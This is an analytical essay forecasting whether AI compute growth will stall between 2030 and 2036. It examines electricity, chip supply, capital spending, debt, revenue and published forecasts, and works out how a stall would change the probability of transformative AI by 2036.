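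Solar panels with batteries need no turbine. Where developers have disclosed how they will generate power, renewables and batteries account for 38 per cent of site capacity and gas for 48 per cent, according to Wood Mackenzie findings reported in DCNN's *US data centre pipeline growth slows in Q1*. McKinsey expects solar with storage to grow strongly after 2030, but mainly as part of the wider grid, because a data centre that relied on it alone would need very large reserves for cloudy periods.

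Data centres could also give up power when the grid is under strain. Texas regulators let one 760 MW campus take power from a neighbouring gas plant on condition that the campus can cut its use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes. Developers have mostly resisted such terms because idle chips are expensive, but an occasional interruption costs much less than waiting a year for a connection.

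Building data centers abroad would avoid American permits. Google announced a $15 billion investment in Malaysia just after the November elections, but at $50 billion a gigawatt that would pay for only about 0.3 GW. Gas-powered sites abroad would compete with American ones for the same turbines.

With distributed training, developers don't need to find all the power in one place. Each data centre processes part of a batch of data, then exchanges updates with the others before the next batch begins. Epoch AI considered data centres joined by an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre, in which each exchange takes at least 0.11 seconds. In 300 days, the data centres could make about 240 million updates, enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP if each batch holds 60 million tokens. The capacity of the cables would limit the run further, to between 3 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, but developers can add fibre cheaply.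 Google has already trained models across several campuses. So the power available at a single site is unlikely to cap training runs, and the total supply matters more.

### Delays and lasting ceilings

A ceiling that slows compute growth every year would reduce compute in 2036 far more than a delay that postpones growth by a year. Suppose compute grows 2.5 times a year. If every project opened a year late, compute in 2036 would be 2.5 times smaller than planned. If growth instead fell to 1.5 times a year at the end of 2030, compute at the end of 2036 would be about 21 times smaller. Delays would match this slowdown only if they kept lengthening, so that each 2.5-fold increase took about two years and three months instead of one year.

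Most of the problems in 2026 are one-off delays. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) predicts that American developers will add 121 GW of data center capacity between 2027 and 2030, and that a new Texas pause lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 GW of that. Extending the pauses for another year would delay more than 10 GW, but most of that would still open by the end of 2030. About half of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028 is already under construction or has a roof, and slow construction delays far more capacity than the pauses do.

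The analytics firm Orennia estimated that a much larger amount of planned capacity, 191 GW, was newly at risk after the elections (Wilden 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). Orennia counts plans exposed to a change in policy, many of which developers might never have carried out, while Rystad Energy counts the delay to projects it expects them to build. Rystad Energy's figure is the better guide to compute, although it depends on the pauses ending. If approvals took six to eight months instead of two to resume after the Texas pause, the delay would rise to about 7 GW.

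The rules that follow the pauses may outlast them. Virginia will require new data centres to commit to 14 years of payments and to provide collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt. The collateral is about 3 per cent of a data centre's cost, so it will deter speculators much more than the companies that train the largest models.

### Power growth after 2030

McKinsey projects that power demand from computing hardware in American data centres will grow by about 27 per cent a year, to 121 GW in 2030. In its slides from early 2026, 27 per cent had been the fastest of three scenarios and 19 per cent the slowest. It expects slower growth from 2030 to 2035 in every scenario. In its central scenario, demand in 2035 is seven times the 2025 level, which implies growth of about 16 per cent a year after 2030.

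The table combines power growth with the two rates of efficiency improvement. Its second and third rows assume that builders keep adding 26 GW a year, the amount McKinsey's projection implies for 2030.

| American data-centre power | Yearly growth in power | Growth factor of compute, efficiency up 26% a year | Growth factor of compute, efficiency up 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, to 2030 | 27% | 1.60 | 1.78 |
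| Constant additions, in 2031 | 21% | 1.53 | 1.70 |
| Constant additions, in 2036 | 10% | 1.39 | 1.55 |
| McKinsey, 2030–35 | 16% | 1.47 | 1.63 |

These rates are close to the threshold for a stall. If builders kept adding the same amount of capacity each year, and efficiency improved at the lower rate, compute growth would fall below 1.5 times a year in 2032. But the table covers all data centres, and AI's share of them is rising. While that continues, the power available for AI should grow faster than the total.

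McKinsey projects a slowdown because it expects demand for chips to approach saturation, companies to adopt AI more slowly, and owners to replace old chips with more efficient ones instead of building new sites. Those replacements would add compute without adding power. None of these reasons is a physical limit on electricity. McKinsey is also a consultancy that advises power companies and their customers, and it says that uncertainty increases after 2030. Its projection is therefore weak evidence that power will limit compute growth, though it shows that an informed forecaster can expect a near stall without assuming a crisis.

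The obstacles that take longest to remove are more likely to be the main constraints before 2031 than to last through the 2030s. A turbine ordered in 2026 arrives in 2031, and a transmission line begun in 2026 could open by 2036. For electricity to stall compute growth from 2031 to 2036, power companies and manufacturers would have to keep underestimating demand, or governments would have to turn temporary pauses into lasting limits.

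## Whether capital and construction times will limit compute growth

Developers have to pay for chips and data centres before they can earn anything from them. A lack of money could therefore stall compute growth even if factories and power companies could supply more. Measured in money, the growth of compute has two parts:

growth factor of compute = growth factor of spending × growth factor of compute per dollar

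Epoch AI's estimates of the yearly gain in compute per dollar range from about 30 to 40 per cent. At 40 per cent, compute growth falls to or below the stall threshold of 1.5 times a year only if spending grows by about 7 per cent a year or less. At 30 per cent, spending growth of about 15 per cent a year or less is enough to cause a stall.

### Nesov's calculation

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* argues that spending will stop rising. He compared the largest training systems at two-year intervals and extended the trend in their cost.

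| Year | Training system | Speed, in 16-bit FLOP per second | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 Nvidia A100s, used for GPT-4 | 7 × 10¹⁸ | Not estimated |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips at OpenAI's Abilene site | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | Projection | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |
| 2030 | Projection | Not estimated | $770 billion |

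Between 2022 and 2026, computing speed grew by a factor of about 3.55 a year. Compute per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, so spending grew by a factor of about 2.5 (3.55 / 1.4). This is close to the 2.35 that Nesov calculated from the costs of the 2024 and 2026 systems.

Nesov considered a $140 billion training system borderline plausible, but thought nobody would pay $770 billion for one in 2030 unless AI had become far more capable by then. If spending stopped at $140 billion, training systems would improve only as fast as compute per dollar, by 1.4 times a year, which counts as a stall. Repeating the 2,000-fold gain of 2022–2028 would then take another 22 years. Nesov did not particularly expect this but could not confidently rule it out.

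One reader of the post expected Nvidia's profit margins to mostly disappear by 2030, which would make data centres 30 to 60 per cent cheaper. Nesov replied that developers would use the saving to buy more chips, and that even a 60 per cent saving would shorten the 22 years by less than three. If margins fell before 2030, the slowdown afterwards would look sharper.

Another commenter expected that once AI had absorbed the spare capacity of chip factories, chip production would grow by a factor of 1.3 a year and chip performance by 1.2, for a combined factor of 1.56. Nesov reached a similar rate by assuming that investment would rise by 10 per cent a year. He reasoned that technology giants now spend three to four times as much a year as the largest projects of the dot-com boom cost 25 years earlier. Assuming this growth in investment, he moved the end of the second 2,000-fold gain from 2050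 to about 2045. But he expected investment to suffer badly in the early 2030s and recover later, so growth between 2030 and 2036 could be well below the long-run average.

Another objection is that the slowdown could be worse because chip designers pay for research out of their sales. If sales stopped growing, research budgets would too, and compute per dollar might almost stop improving. Nesov answered that compute per dollar has kept improving for decades, even as the causes of the improvement changed. He added that research funded during the current boom will take years to reach finished chips, which could sustain progress in the 2030s. Neither side had data from a period when spending on AI chips was flat.

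### Longer lead times

Growth could slow even if investors had enough money. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argue that investors will not risk a thousandfold expansion at once, because they don't know what it will earn. They are more likely to expand tenfold, see how much the resulting AI systems earn, and then decide whether to continue. Each round takes longer than the last because larger projects need things that nobody has built yet.

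| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

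Edelman and Ho conclude that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. They estimate that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2 times a year. At that pace, its compute would be worth $1 trillion by about 2030. Allowing for longer lead times, they expect it to reach that size some five years later.

Longer lead times slow every round of investment, so they delay the rise from $15 billion to $1 trillion by more than a year per tenfold increase. That rise takes fewer than two tenfold increases, so adding a year for each would move the date only to about 2032. Suppose instead that a developer multiplies its compute by 2.2 in each round, then waits one lead time before the next. If the lead time starts at one year and lengthens as Edelman and Ho estimate, reaching $1 trillion takes about ten years instead of five. By the end, spending grows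 by a factor of about 1.3 a year. With compute per dollar improving by 40 per cent a year, compute still grows by a factor of about 1.85 a year, so longer lead times alone would not cause a stall.

Edelman and Ho give several reasons for doubt. Better benchmarks might let investors judge a system's returns before it is in use. Companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and a government in a hurry could pay to speed everything up. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, though a project of that size usually takes about two years. Robots and AI could also shorten construction. The exact delay is also uncertain. Near the end of the article, they refer to a delay that grows by eight months per tenfold expansion instead of a year, and they consider four months plausible.

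### Spending in 2026

So far, spending has not slowed. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, and planned $720–740 billion for the full year. In October, only Microsoft lowered its plan. It cut $5 billion because other companies delivered data-centre capacity late, which points to long lead times more than to a shortage of money.

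OpenAI's spending has grown faster than Edelman and Ho assumed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the company planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The lead-time model could still hold, because OpenAI mostly rents its compute and could expand by renting chips that cloud companies had already ordered. As OpenAI's share of the world's chips rises, it will depend more on new factories and power plants.

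Nesov's projection for 2028 looks slightly high. In the discussion of his post, he thought a 2-gigawatt site was more likely that year than the 5 gigawatts the trend implied. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, Microsoft's 2.3-gigawatt Fairwater site, the largest known project for 2028, would cost about $87 billion.

Forecasters still expect capital spending to grow rapidly in 2027. Bank of America expects the largest cloud companies to spend up to $1.16 trillion (LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*). *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* reports that Nvidia, which profits from the spending, forecast about $1.3 trillion for the five largest. The research firm TrendForce expects nine companies, including four Chinese ones, to spend more than $1.5 trillion, a rise of 60 per cent (Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed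 USD1.5 tln in 2027*).

Analysts expect hyperscalers' capital expenditure to almost stop growing after 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives consensus forecasts of $777 billion for 2026, $1.1 trillion for 2027 and between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion in each year to 2030. That is close to Nesov's scenario. If the world's compute stock grows 2.5 times in 2027, and spending then stays flat while compute per dollar rises by 40 per cent a year, the stock would grow about 1.8 times in 2028 and just under 1.5 times in 2031. This calculation ignores the retirement of old chips. On this forecast, the slowdown would begin almost exactly when the claim about 2036 requires it.

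However, analysts' recent forecasts have been far too low. Their consensus for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to Reuters figures cited by The Next Web (2026). If analysts can underestimate the current year's spending by a third, their forecasts for 2030 are weak evidence of a plateau.

But rapid growth would soon become very expensive. For new compute to keep growing 2.5 times a year, spending would have to rise about 1.8 times a year, from $1.1 trillion in 2027 to more than $6 trillion in 2030, or roughly 6 per cent of today's world output. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold annual growth would require spending to more than double every year, and thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth. Growth in spending could therefore slow a great deal after 2027 and still stay above the 7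 per cent that separates a slowdown from a stall.

OpenAI's plans to 2030 are harder to interpret. In August 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said OpenAI had committed to building 12 gigawatts by 2030, according to Fakti.bg. That would cost about $460 billion at Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt. Outside forecasters expect OpenAI to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. If 12 gigawatts were its total at the end of 2030, its power would grow only about 1.2 times a year, and its compute about 1.7 times a year if chips became 40 per cent more efficient annually. But OpenAI's internal forecast is that it will pass 10 gigawatts in 2027, so the commitment may cover only sites with Nvidia's chips.

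### Cash and debt

The largest cloud companies used to pay for new data centres out of their own cash. Their capital spending has been growing by about 70 per cent a year, while their operating cash flow has grown by 23 per cent. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that spending would exceed operating cash flow in the third quarter, and it did at three of the four largest companies. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had a combined negative free cash flow of $45.2 billion, while Microsoft had positive free cash flow of $18.6 billion, according to Financial Times figures relayed by Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*. The four companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after publishing their results.

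Relying on their own cash would slow the companies' compute growth but not stall it. If spending grew only as fast as cash flow, at 23 per cent a year, and compute per dollar grew by 40 per cent a year, the amount of compute they bought would still grow about 1.7-fold each year. Growth would stall only if cash flow also stopped growing quickly or shareholders demanded more of it back.

For now, the companies are borrowing. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued an average of $28 billion of American corporate bonds a year between 2020 and 2024, and $121 billion in 2025, according to Bank of America figures quoted in scenarica's *The Crossover*. LaC News24 reports that they issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Bank of America expects their spending to exceed their cash flow by about $163 billion in 2027.

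Lenders are also willing to finance a much younger company, Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for data centres and chips that Anthropic will use. The debt comes from a programme Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Most of the money goes to a separate company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the lenders, who can sell the chips if Anthropic defaults.

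The interest rates on the chip debt indicate how willing lenders are to bear Anthropic's risk. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, has promised to cover many of the losses on $30 billion of the debt, the largest part of which pays 5.75 per cent. Lenders provided another $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection, at 8.5 per cent. These lenders also have a lower claim on the assets, which raises the rate they charge, so Broadcom's promise lowers the rate by at most the difference of 2.75 percentage points.

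Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. The evidence for this is good for the next year or two but weaker for the 2030s. In a downturn, suppliers who guarantee their customers' debts would lose sales and have to pay on the guarantees at the same time, so they might be unable to support developers when developers most needed it.

### The warnings of October and November

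The chief executives of Broadcom and Intel expect money to become a bigger problem than physical supply. At a conference in Singapore in October 2026, Broadcom's Hock Tan said that shortages keep shifting among wafers, memory, power and land, but that capital may be the biggest constraint (The Standard's *Intel and Broadcom chiefs*). He thought the memory shortage could ease within a year and wafer supply could improve by 2028 or 2029 (wallstreet-online's *Intel und Broadcom schlagen Alarm*). Intel's Lip-Bu Tan pointed to the rising cost of capital and said investors would want measurable returns.

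Neither man predicted an early stall. Hock Tan expected demand for compute to exceed supply until 2029 and possibly 2030, but said he did not know what would happen in those years. He thought the boom could cool if businesses adopted AI more slowly or the best models stopped improving so fast. His warning is somewhat more credible because Broadcom could owe up to $29 billion if Anthropic stopped paying for its chips.

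By November, some of the specialised cloud companies that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out were under strain. CoreWeave paid $846 million in interest in the third quarter, and its chief executive said it would not expand if the cost was too high. Another, IREN, had net debt of $4.43 billion, up from $216 million, and its shares fell 42 per cent in a month, Fakti.bg reports.

These companies are too small to stall the industry. Two of them, CoreWeave and Nebius, account for about 7 per cent of the spending planned by the eight companies listed in *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht*. Larger companies could take over their sites if customers still wanted the capacity. The strain on them matters more as an early sign of what lenders and shareholders will tolerate, because these companies have no search or online retail business to pay their debts if AI revenue falls short.

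### The revenue that would pay for a trillion dollars a year

S&P Global (2026) says an investment cycle reaches its turning point when the return on the next investment no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. For AI investment to continue, revenue must grow fast enough to pay for each expansion.

The revenue needed for $1 trillion of investment can be estimated from four assumptions:

- Investors require a return of 10 per cent a year, slightly more than the 8.5 per cent on Anthropic's riskiest chip debt.
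- Servers and networking equipment take 65 per cent of the money and last six years, as at Alphabet. Buildings take the rest and last 20 years, within Alphabet's range of 7 to 40.
- A gigawatt costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, on Epoch AI's figures.
- AI companies spend 60 per cent of their revenue on compute. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion of its $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

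The yearly payment that recovers an investment with a return of r over n years is

payment = investment × r ÷ [1 − (1 + r)^(−n)]

This gives $149 billion a year for the servers and $41 billion for the buildings. The $1 trillion buys 26 gigawatts of capacity, which costs another $24 billion a year to run. The total is $214 billion a year. If compute takes 60 per cent of revenue, AI companies need about $360 billion of additional revenue a year. The table shows how much this revenue figure depends on each assumption.

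| Assumption changed | Extra yearly revenue needed per $1 trillion invested |
|---|---|
| None | $360 billion |
| Investors accept a return of 6 per cent | $310 billion |
| Investors require 15 per cent | $420 billion |
| Servers last four years | $450 billion |
| Compute takes 80 per cent of revenue | $270 billion |
| Compute takes 40 per cent of revenue | $540 billion |

Interest rates matter less than how long the chips remain useful or what share of revenue is left for compute. Raising the required return from 10 to 15 per cent would increase the revenue needed by only about a sixth. Higher borrowing costs alone are therefore unlikely to end the boom if revenue keeps growing quickly.

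If companies invest $1 trillion every year, the annual revenue they need rises by $360 billion each year until the earliest servers wear out. After six years it reaches about $2.1 trillion, roughly a tenth of what Erdil estimates the world pays for work that people can do remotely. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate that all generative AI companies together were earning nearly $200 billion a year in August 2026. Their revenue would have to grow about tenfold in six years, or about 50% a year. The revenue needed from AI is actually lower, because some of the data centres serve advertising and ordinary cloud computing, which have their own revenue.

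By this measure, revenue in 2026 was roughly keeping up with the previous year's investment. The $416 billion that the largest cloud companies invested in 2025 would need about $150 billion of additional yearly revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic alone added $75 billion between January and August, growing from $30 billion to $105 billion a year. The $777 billion of investment expected for 2026 would need almost $280 billion more, of which the two companies would supply $210 billion if they tripled their August revenue. To keep up with investment, revenue therefore has to grow at close to its recent pace for at least another year.

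Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 per cent in the third quarter, down from 144 per cent in the second (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). At the third-quarter rate, revenue would still multiply by 4.7 in a year. Price cuts and discounts reduced the quarter's revenue by about $600 million, and the cost of compute rented at short notice helped turn an operating profit into a loss of $567 million.

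Anthropic has committed to spending $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. These commitments make a sudden drop in spending less likely, because Anthropic must pay even if it grows more slowly than expected. They also increase the damage to its suppliers and lenders if it cannot pay.

You and Bye don't know whether the growth will last. Coding agents may have brought only a temporary burst, as ChatGPT did when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 and then threefold in 2024. Alternatively, more capable systems may open further markets. You and Bye expect that revenue would keep rising for a while even if AI stopped improving, because more people would adopt it. If the two companies' combined revenue passed $300 billion by August 2027 and progress then stopped, they think AI would still eventually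 become a trillion-dollar industry. On the assumptions above, revenue of $1 trillion a year could sustain about half a trillion dollars of yearly investment, less than the largest cloud companies are spending in 2026.

Long construction times make mistakes about revenue more costly. Suppose a company expects demand to triple every year and must order capacity two years ahead, so it orders enough for nine times today's demand. If demand then grows only 50% a year, the company will need 2.25 times today's capacity when the order arrives, a quarter of what it bought. At that growth rate, it would need no further deliveries for almost three and a half years. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned in November that several chipmakers may be counting on the same orders from the same few AI companies, which could make the surplus larger.

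## How likely a stall is

Shortages of chips, electricity or capital could each slow compute growth after 2030, and most forecasters who have studied these limits expect some slowdown. A stall would be much more severe. By Epoch AI's figures, it would require growth in the computing power of new AI chips to fall from about 2.5 times a year to 1.5 times or less and stay there.

### Forecasts of compute growth after 2030

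The most confident forecasts of continued growth stop at 2030. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, calls extrapolating present trends to that year a strong baseline, because extrapolation has worked well for a decade and arguments for an imminent slowdown have often been weak. If those trends continue, the clusters that train the leading models would cost more than $100 billion by 2030. Epoch AI is much less confident about later years, because it thinks compute could keep growing at its recent pace only if AI transformed the economy.

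Two sources of growth will probably run out around 2030. One is the leading developers' rising share of the world's chips. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's AI compute, and their share grows by a third a year. It doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. After that, their compute can grow little faster than the world's supply.

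Longer training runs have also contributed to the growth in training compute. Epoch AI found that the length of runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects them to reach nine months around 2027 (90 per cent interval 2025 to 2029), and runs longer than that not to be worthwhile. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute that had been growing fivefold a year would grow about 3.6-fold a year, unless developers compensated by adding chips faster.

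Forecasts of electricity use imply growth closer to a stall. *Latest BloombergNEF US data center capacity forecast*, a summary posted on a forum of the investment society CFA UK, puts American data centre capacity at 118 GW in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035, which is growth of about 10 per cent a year. If computation per watt improves by 26 to 40 per cent a year, the range used earlier for electricity, compute would grow by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.55 a year.

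The table sorts the main forecasts, converting power to compute in the same way.

| Forecast | What it covers | Yearly growth factor of compute | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, extending trends | Training compute | About 4 to 5 until 2030, no forecast afterwards | Continued growth |
| Epoch AI, longer lead times | One developer's compute | About 2 on average, 2025–2035 | Slowdown |
| Kwa for METR, approximating the AI Futures Model | Compute for AI development | 2 in 2030, about 1.8 in 2036 | Slowdown |
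| Europe 2031 | AI data centres worldwide | 1.6 to 1.75 in 2031 | Slowdown |
| BloombergNEF | All American data centres | 1.4 to 1.55, 2030–2035 | Borderline |
| 80,000 Hours, if lithography machines run short | Compute for training AI | About 1.5 from 2029 | Borderline |
| Nesov in *Slowdown After 2028*, if spending stops rising | Largest training systems | 1.4 | Stall |

The last two rows are conditional. 80,000 Hours says there is "a good chance" that compute growth will start to slow after 2028, but says only that a shortage limiting growth to 50 per cent a year is possible. Nesov did not particularly expect spending to stop rising.

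Several of the forecasts also share a source. Kwa copied the general shape of the AI Futures Project's compute path, and Europe 2031 extended the same group's work. According to an earlier draft of Europe 2031, the AI Futures forecast ended at 300 GW in 2030, and Europe 2031 fitted a logistic curve to get 373 GW for 2031. Logistic curves always flatten eventually, so the low growth rate for 2031 partly reflects the choice of curve.

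### How reliable the forecasts are

Forecasts of a sharp slowdown have a poor record. When sales of AI data-centre chips were $78 billion a year, the research firm Omdia predicted that growth would slow sharply from 2026 and that sales would reach $151 billion in 2029, according to UKTIN's *Omdia*. The four largest cloud companies now spend more than $151 billion on capital projects in a single quarter, much of it on AI chips.

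BloombergNEF has also raised its forecast since December 2025, by 52 per cent for 2030 and 83 per cent for 2035. The December forecast must therefore have been about 78 GW for 2030 and 106 GW for 2035, with growth of only 6 per cent a year between them. Because the 2035 figure changed so much in one revision, the forecast is weak evidence of a stall.

*The AI Power Surge*, a study by the Washington policy institute CSIS, modelled investment booms lasting two years, five years, and eight years or more. In the most aggressive case, cumulative capital spending reached $2.35 trillion by 2030. On the consensus forecasts given earlier, the largest cloud companies alone will spend about $2.3 trillion from 2025 through 2027, although some of that is for ordinary cloud computing.

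Forecasters have also been too optimistic. In 2025 the AI Futures Project expected 435 GW of AI compute worldwide by 2030, but it has since cut that to 300 GW. The research firm EIR has a lower forecast of 25 GW of AI chips produced in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35 GW (EnergyNow, 2026). In Europe 2031, the world adds 73 GW in 2031. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since a data centre draws more than twice as much power as its chips alone.

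EIR's forecast is low for 2030 but leaves more room for growth afterwards. In it, AI chips take only about 30 per cent of the world's EUV lithography work in 2030, up from 20 to 25 per cent in 2025. Doubling that share between 2030 and 2036 would add about 12 per cent a year to the growth of AI chip production. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA also sees room for faster growth after 2030. It says bottlenecks have made the most aggressive near-term scenarios less likely, but investment to relieve them could raise electricity demand later.

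None of the forecasts in the table gives a probability that compute growth will fall to 1.5 times a year or less and stay there until 2036. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) say only that it is unclear whether growth will continue at current rates through 2030. The forecasts support a high probability of a slowdown and a lower probability of a stall, but not an exact figure for either. A useful estimate would have to specify whether chip sales, the world's compute stock or training runs stall.

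### What a stall causes and what it indicates

The success of AI affects both the growth of compute and the arrival of TAI. A forecaster who lowers the compute inputs in a model and weights the resulting chance of TAI by the probability of a stall is wrongly assuming that stalls happen regardless of how well AI is working.

Investment is more likely to stop if AI disappoints. If investors expand in steps, as Epoch AI expects, poor returns would end the expansion. A technical problem, such as a shortage of training data, could therefore both cause the stall and delay TAI. Nesov estimated in *Slowdown After 2028* that a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 would ideally use 400 trillion tokens of text. Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion before filtering. If a data shortage made larger training runs less useful, developers would buy fewer chips, and TAI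 would be further away even if chips were plentiful. Epoch AI thinks developers can overcome the shortage, partly with AI-generated text, but does not rule out that it will hold them back.

Commercial success would make a stall less likely, because companies earning trillions of dollars from AI would pay to lift the limits on compute. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that chip factories cost little compared with what customers already pay for AI hardware, so Nvidia could subsidise entire new generations of factories. 80,000 Hours thinks AI revenue could reach trillions of dollars within one to three years if current trends continue.

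However, investors usually wait for revenue before they spend on that scale. Epoch AI notes that Sam Altman's attempt to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024 met with disbelief. It also doubts the GATE model's result that investing $25 trillion immediately would be the best policy. A stall could therefore happen shortly before TAI, if AI had become very capable but had not yet generated enough revenue to pay for the next expansion.

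An invented example shows how much the cause of a stall matters. Suppose that TAI has not arrived by the end of 2030 and is equally likely to be close or far away. If it is close, the chance of TAI by 2036 is 80 per cent without a stall and 40 per cent with one. If it is far away, the chances are 20 and 2 per cent. A stall that happened at random would then cause the overall chance to fall from 50 to 21 per cent.

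Now suppose that investors would cause a stall in 10 per cent of the cases where TAI is close and 60 per cent of the cases where it is far away. When a stall happens, the chance that TAI was close falls from 50 to 14 per cent:

P(close, given a stall) = (0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.14

The chance of TAI by 2036 is then 0.14 × 40 per cent plus 0.86 × 2 per cent, or about 7 per cent. The lost compute accounts for the fall from 50 to 21 per cent, and the rest of the fall comes from the stall being evidence about AI. In this example, someone who saw the stall would be right to put the chance of TAI by 2036 below ten per cent, but only partly because of the lost compute.

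Chip rental prices would help to identify the cause of a slowdown. They would fall if customers had lost interest in AI, and rise if factories or power companies could not keep up with demand. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30 per cent during the year, so a slowdown then would have pointed to a supply shortage.

### Stalls caused by war or regulation

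A war that destroyed chip factories would provide little evidence about how close AI was to being transformative, so it would affect a forecast almost entirely through the lost compute. A recession that began outside the technology industry would also be weaker evidence about AI than a collapse in AI revenue. Not every war would cause a stall. According to a newsletter summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-centre construction and disrupt investment from the Gulf, but would probably not derail the growth of compute.

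Regulation could be a sign that TAI is close, since governments are more likely to restrict AI once it looks powerful or dangerous. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation rather than a prediction, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy would still roughly double every year, and only 8 per cent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. AI with those effects would be transformative, so TAI would arrive before 2036 despite the slowdown.

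The table applies the invented example to three causes, with the same loss of compute in each row but different chances of a stall.

| Cause of the stall | Chance of a stall if TAI is close | Chance of a stall if TAI is far away | Chance of TAI by 2036 after the stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors lose confidence in AI | 10% | 60% | 7% |
| A war unrelated to AI | 30% | 30% | 21% |
| Governments restrict AI because it is powerful | 60% | 10% | 35% |

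The last row assumes that governments restrict only the growth of compute. If they also banned the development of more capable systems and enforced the ban until 2036, the chance of TAI would be much lower.

### How likely a stall would have to be

A forecast made before anyone knows whether compute will stall has to combine both possibilities:

P(TAI by 2036) = s × b + (1 − s) × a

Here s is the probability of a stall, a is the chance of TAI by 2036 without one and b is the chance with one. The formula holds even though stalls and AI's capability are related, provided that a and b include what the stall, or its absence, would reveal. The total is below ten per cent only if

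s > (a − 0.10) ÷ (a − b)

Suppose the chance of TAI by 2036 is 60 per cent under continued growth and 5 per cent under a stall. The overall chance is below 10 per cent only if a stall is more than about 91 per cent likely. If a stall is 50 per cent likely, the overall chance is about 33 per cent, and if it is 75 per cent likely, the overall chance is still about 19 per cent.

The next table shows how likely a stall would have to be with other inputs.

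| Chance of TAI without a stall | 0% with a stall | 5% with a stall | 8% with a stall | 10% or more with a stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 67% | 83% | Never enough |
| 30% | 67% | 80% | 91% | Never enough |
| 60% | 83% | 91% | 96% | Never enough |
| 80% | 88% | 93% | 97% | Never enough |

The upper rows apply to forecasters who expect a gradual slowdown if there is no stall, or who think TAI needs a great deal of compute. Someone who gives TAI a 20 per cent chance without a stall and 5 per cent with one would have to consider a stall about two-thirds likely for their overall chance of TAI to fall below ten per cent. The published forecasts don't support that much confidence in a stall, let alone 91 per cent.

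The 5 per cent figure may also be too low. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that there is a good chance AI could keep speeding up its own software research without more hardware. Forethought calls the paper a rough note and is less confident in it than in its finished work. But the last column applies if the argument is likely enough to be right to raise b to just ten per cent. In the earlier worked example, Davidson's median requirement gave a 32 per cent chance even if the stall slowed algorithmic progress in proportion.

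If s is raised because AI may disappoint, a rises too. Some of the worlds in which TAI was unlikely anyway then count as stalls, so the average chance of TAI in the remaining worlds goes up. In the invented example with nervous investors, a stall is 35 per cent likely and the chance of TAI without one is about 62 per cent, compared with 50 per cent before anyone knows whether investment will hold up. The overall chance is about 43 per cent. A forecaster who lowered b to 7 per cent but kept a at 50 per cent would get 35 per cent, which is too low because it counts the disappointing worlds twice.

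### Todd's three scenarios

Writing for 80,000 Hours in October 2026, Benjamin Todd gave rough probabilities that already allow for slower growth in compute and the research workforce from around 2030. Assuming no major pause, he put 40 per cent on a fast scenario, with transformative effects within a few years; 30 per cent on a medium scenario, with those effects before 2036; and 30 per cent on everything else.

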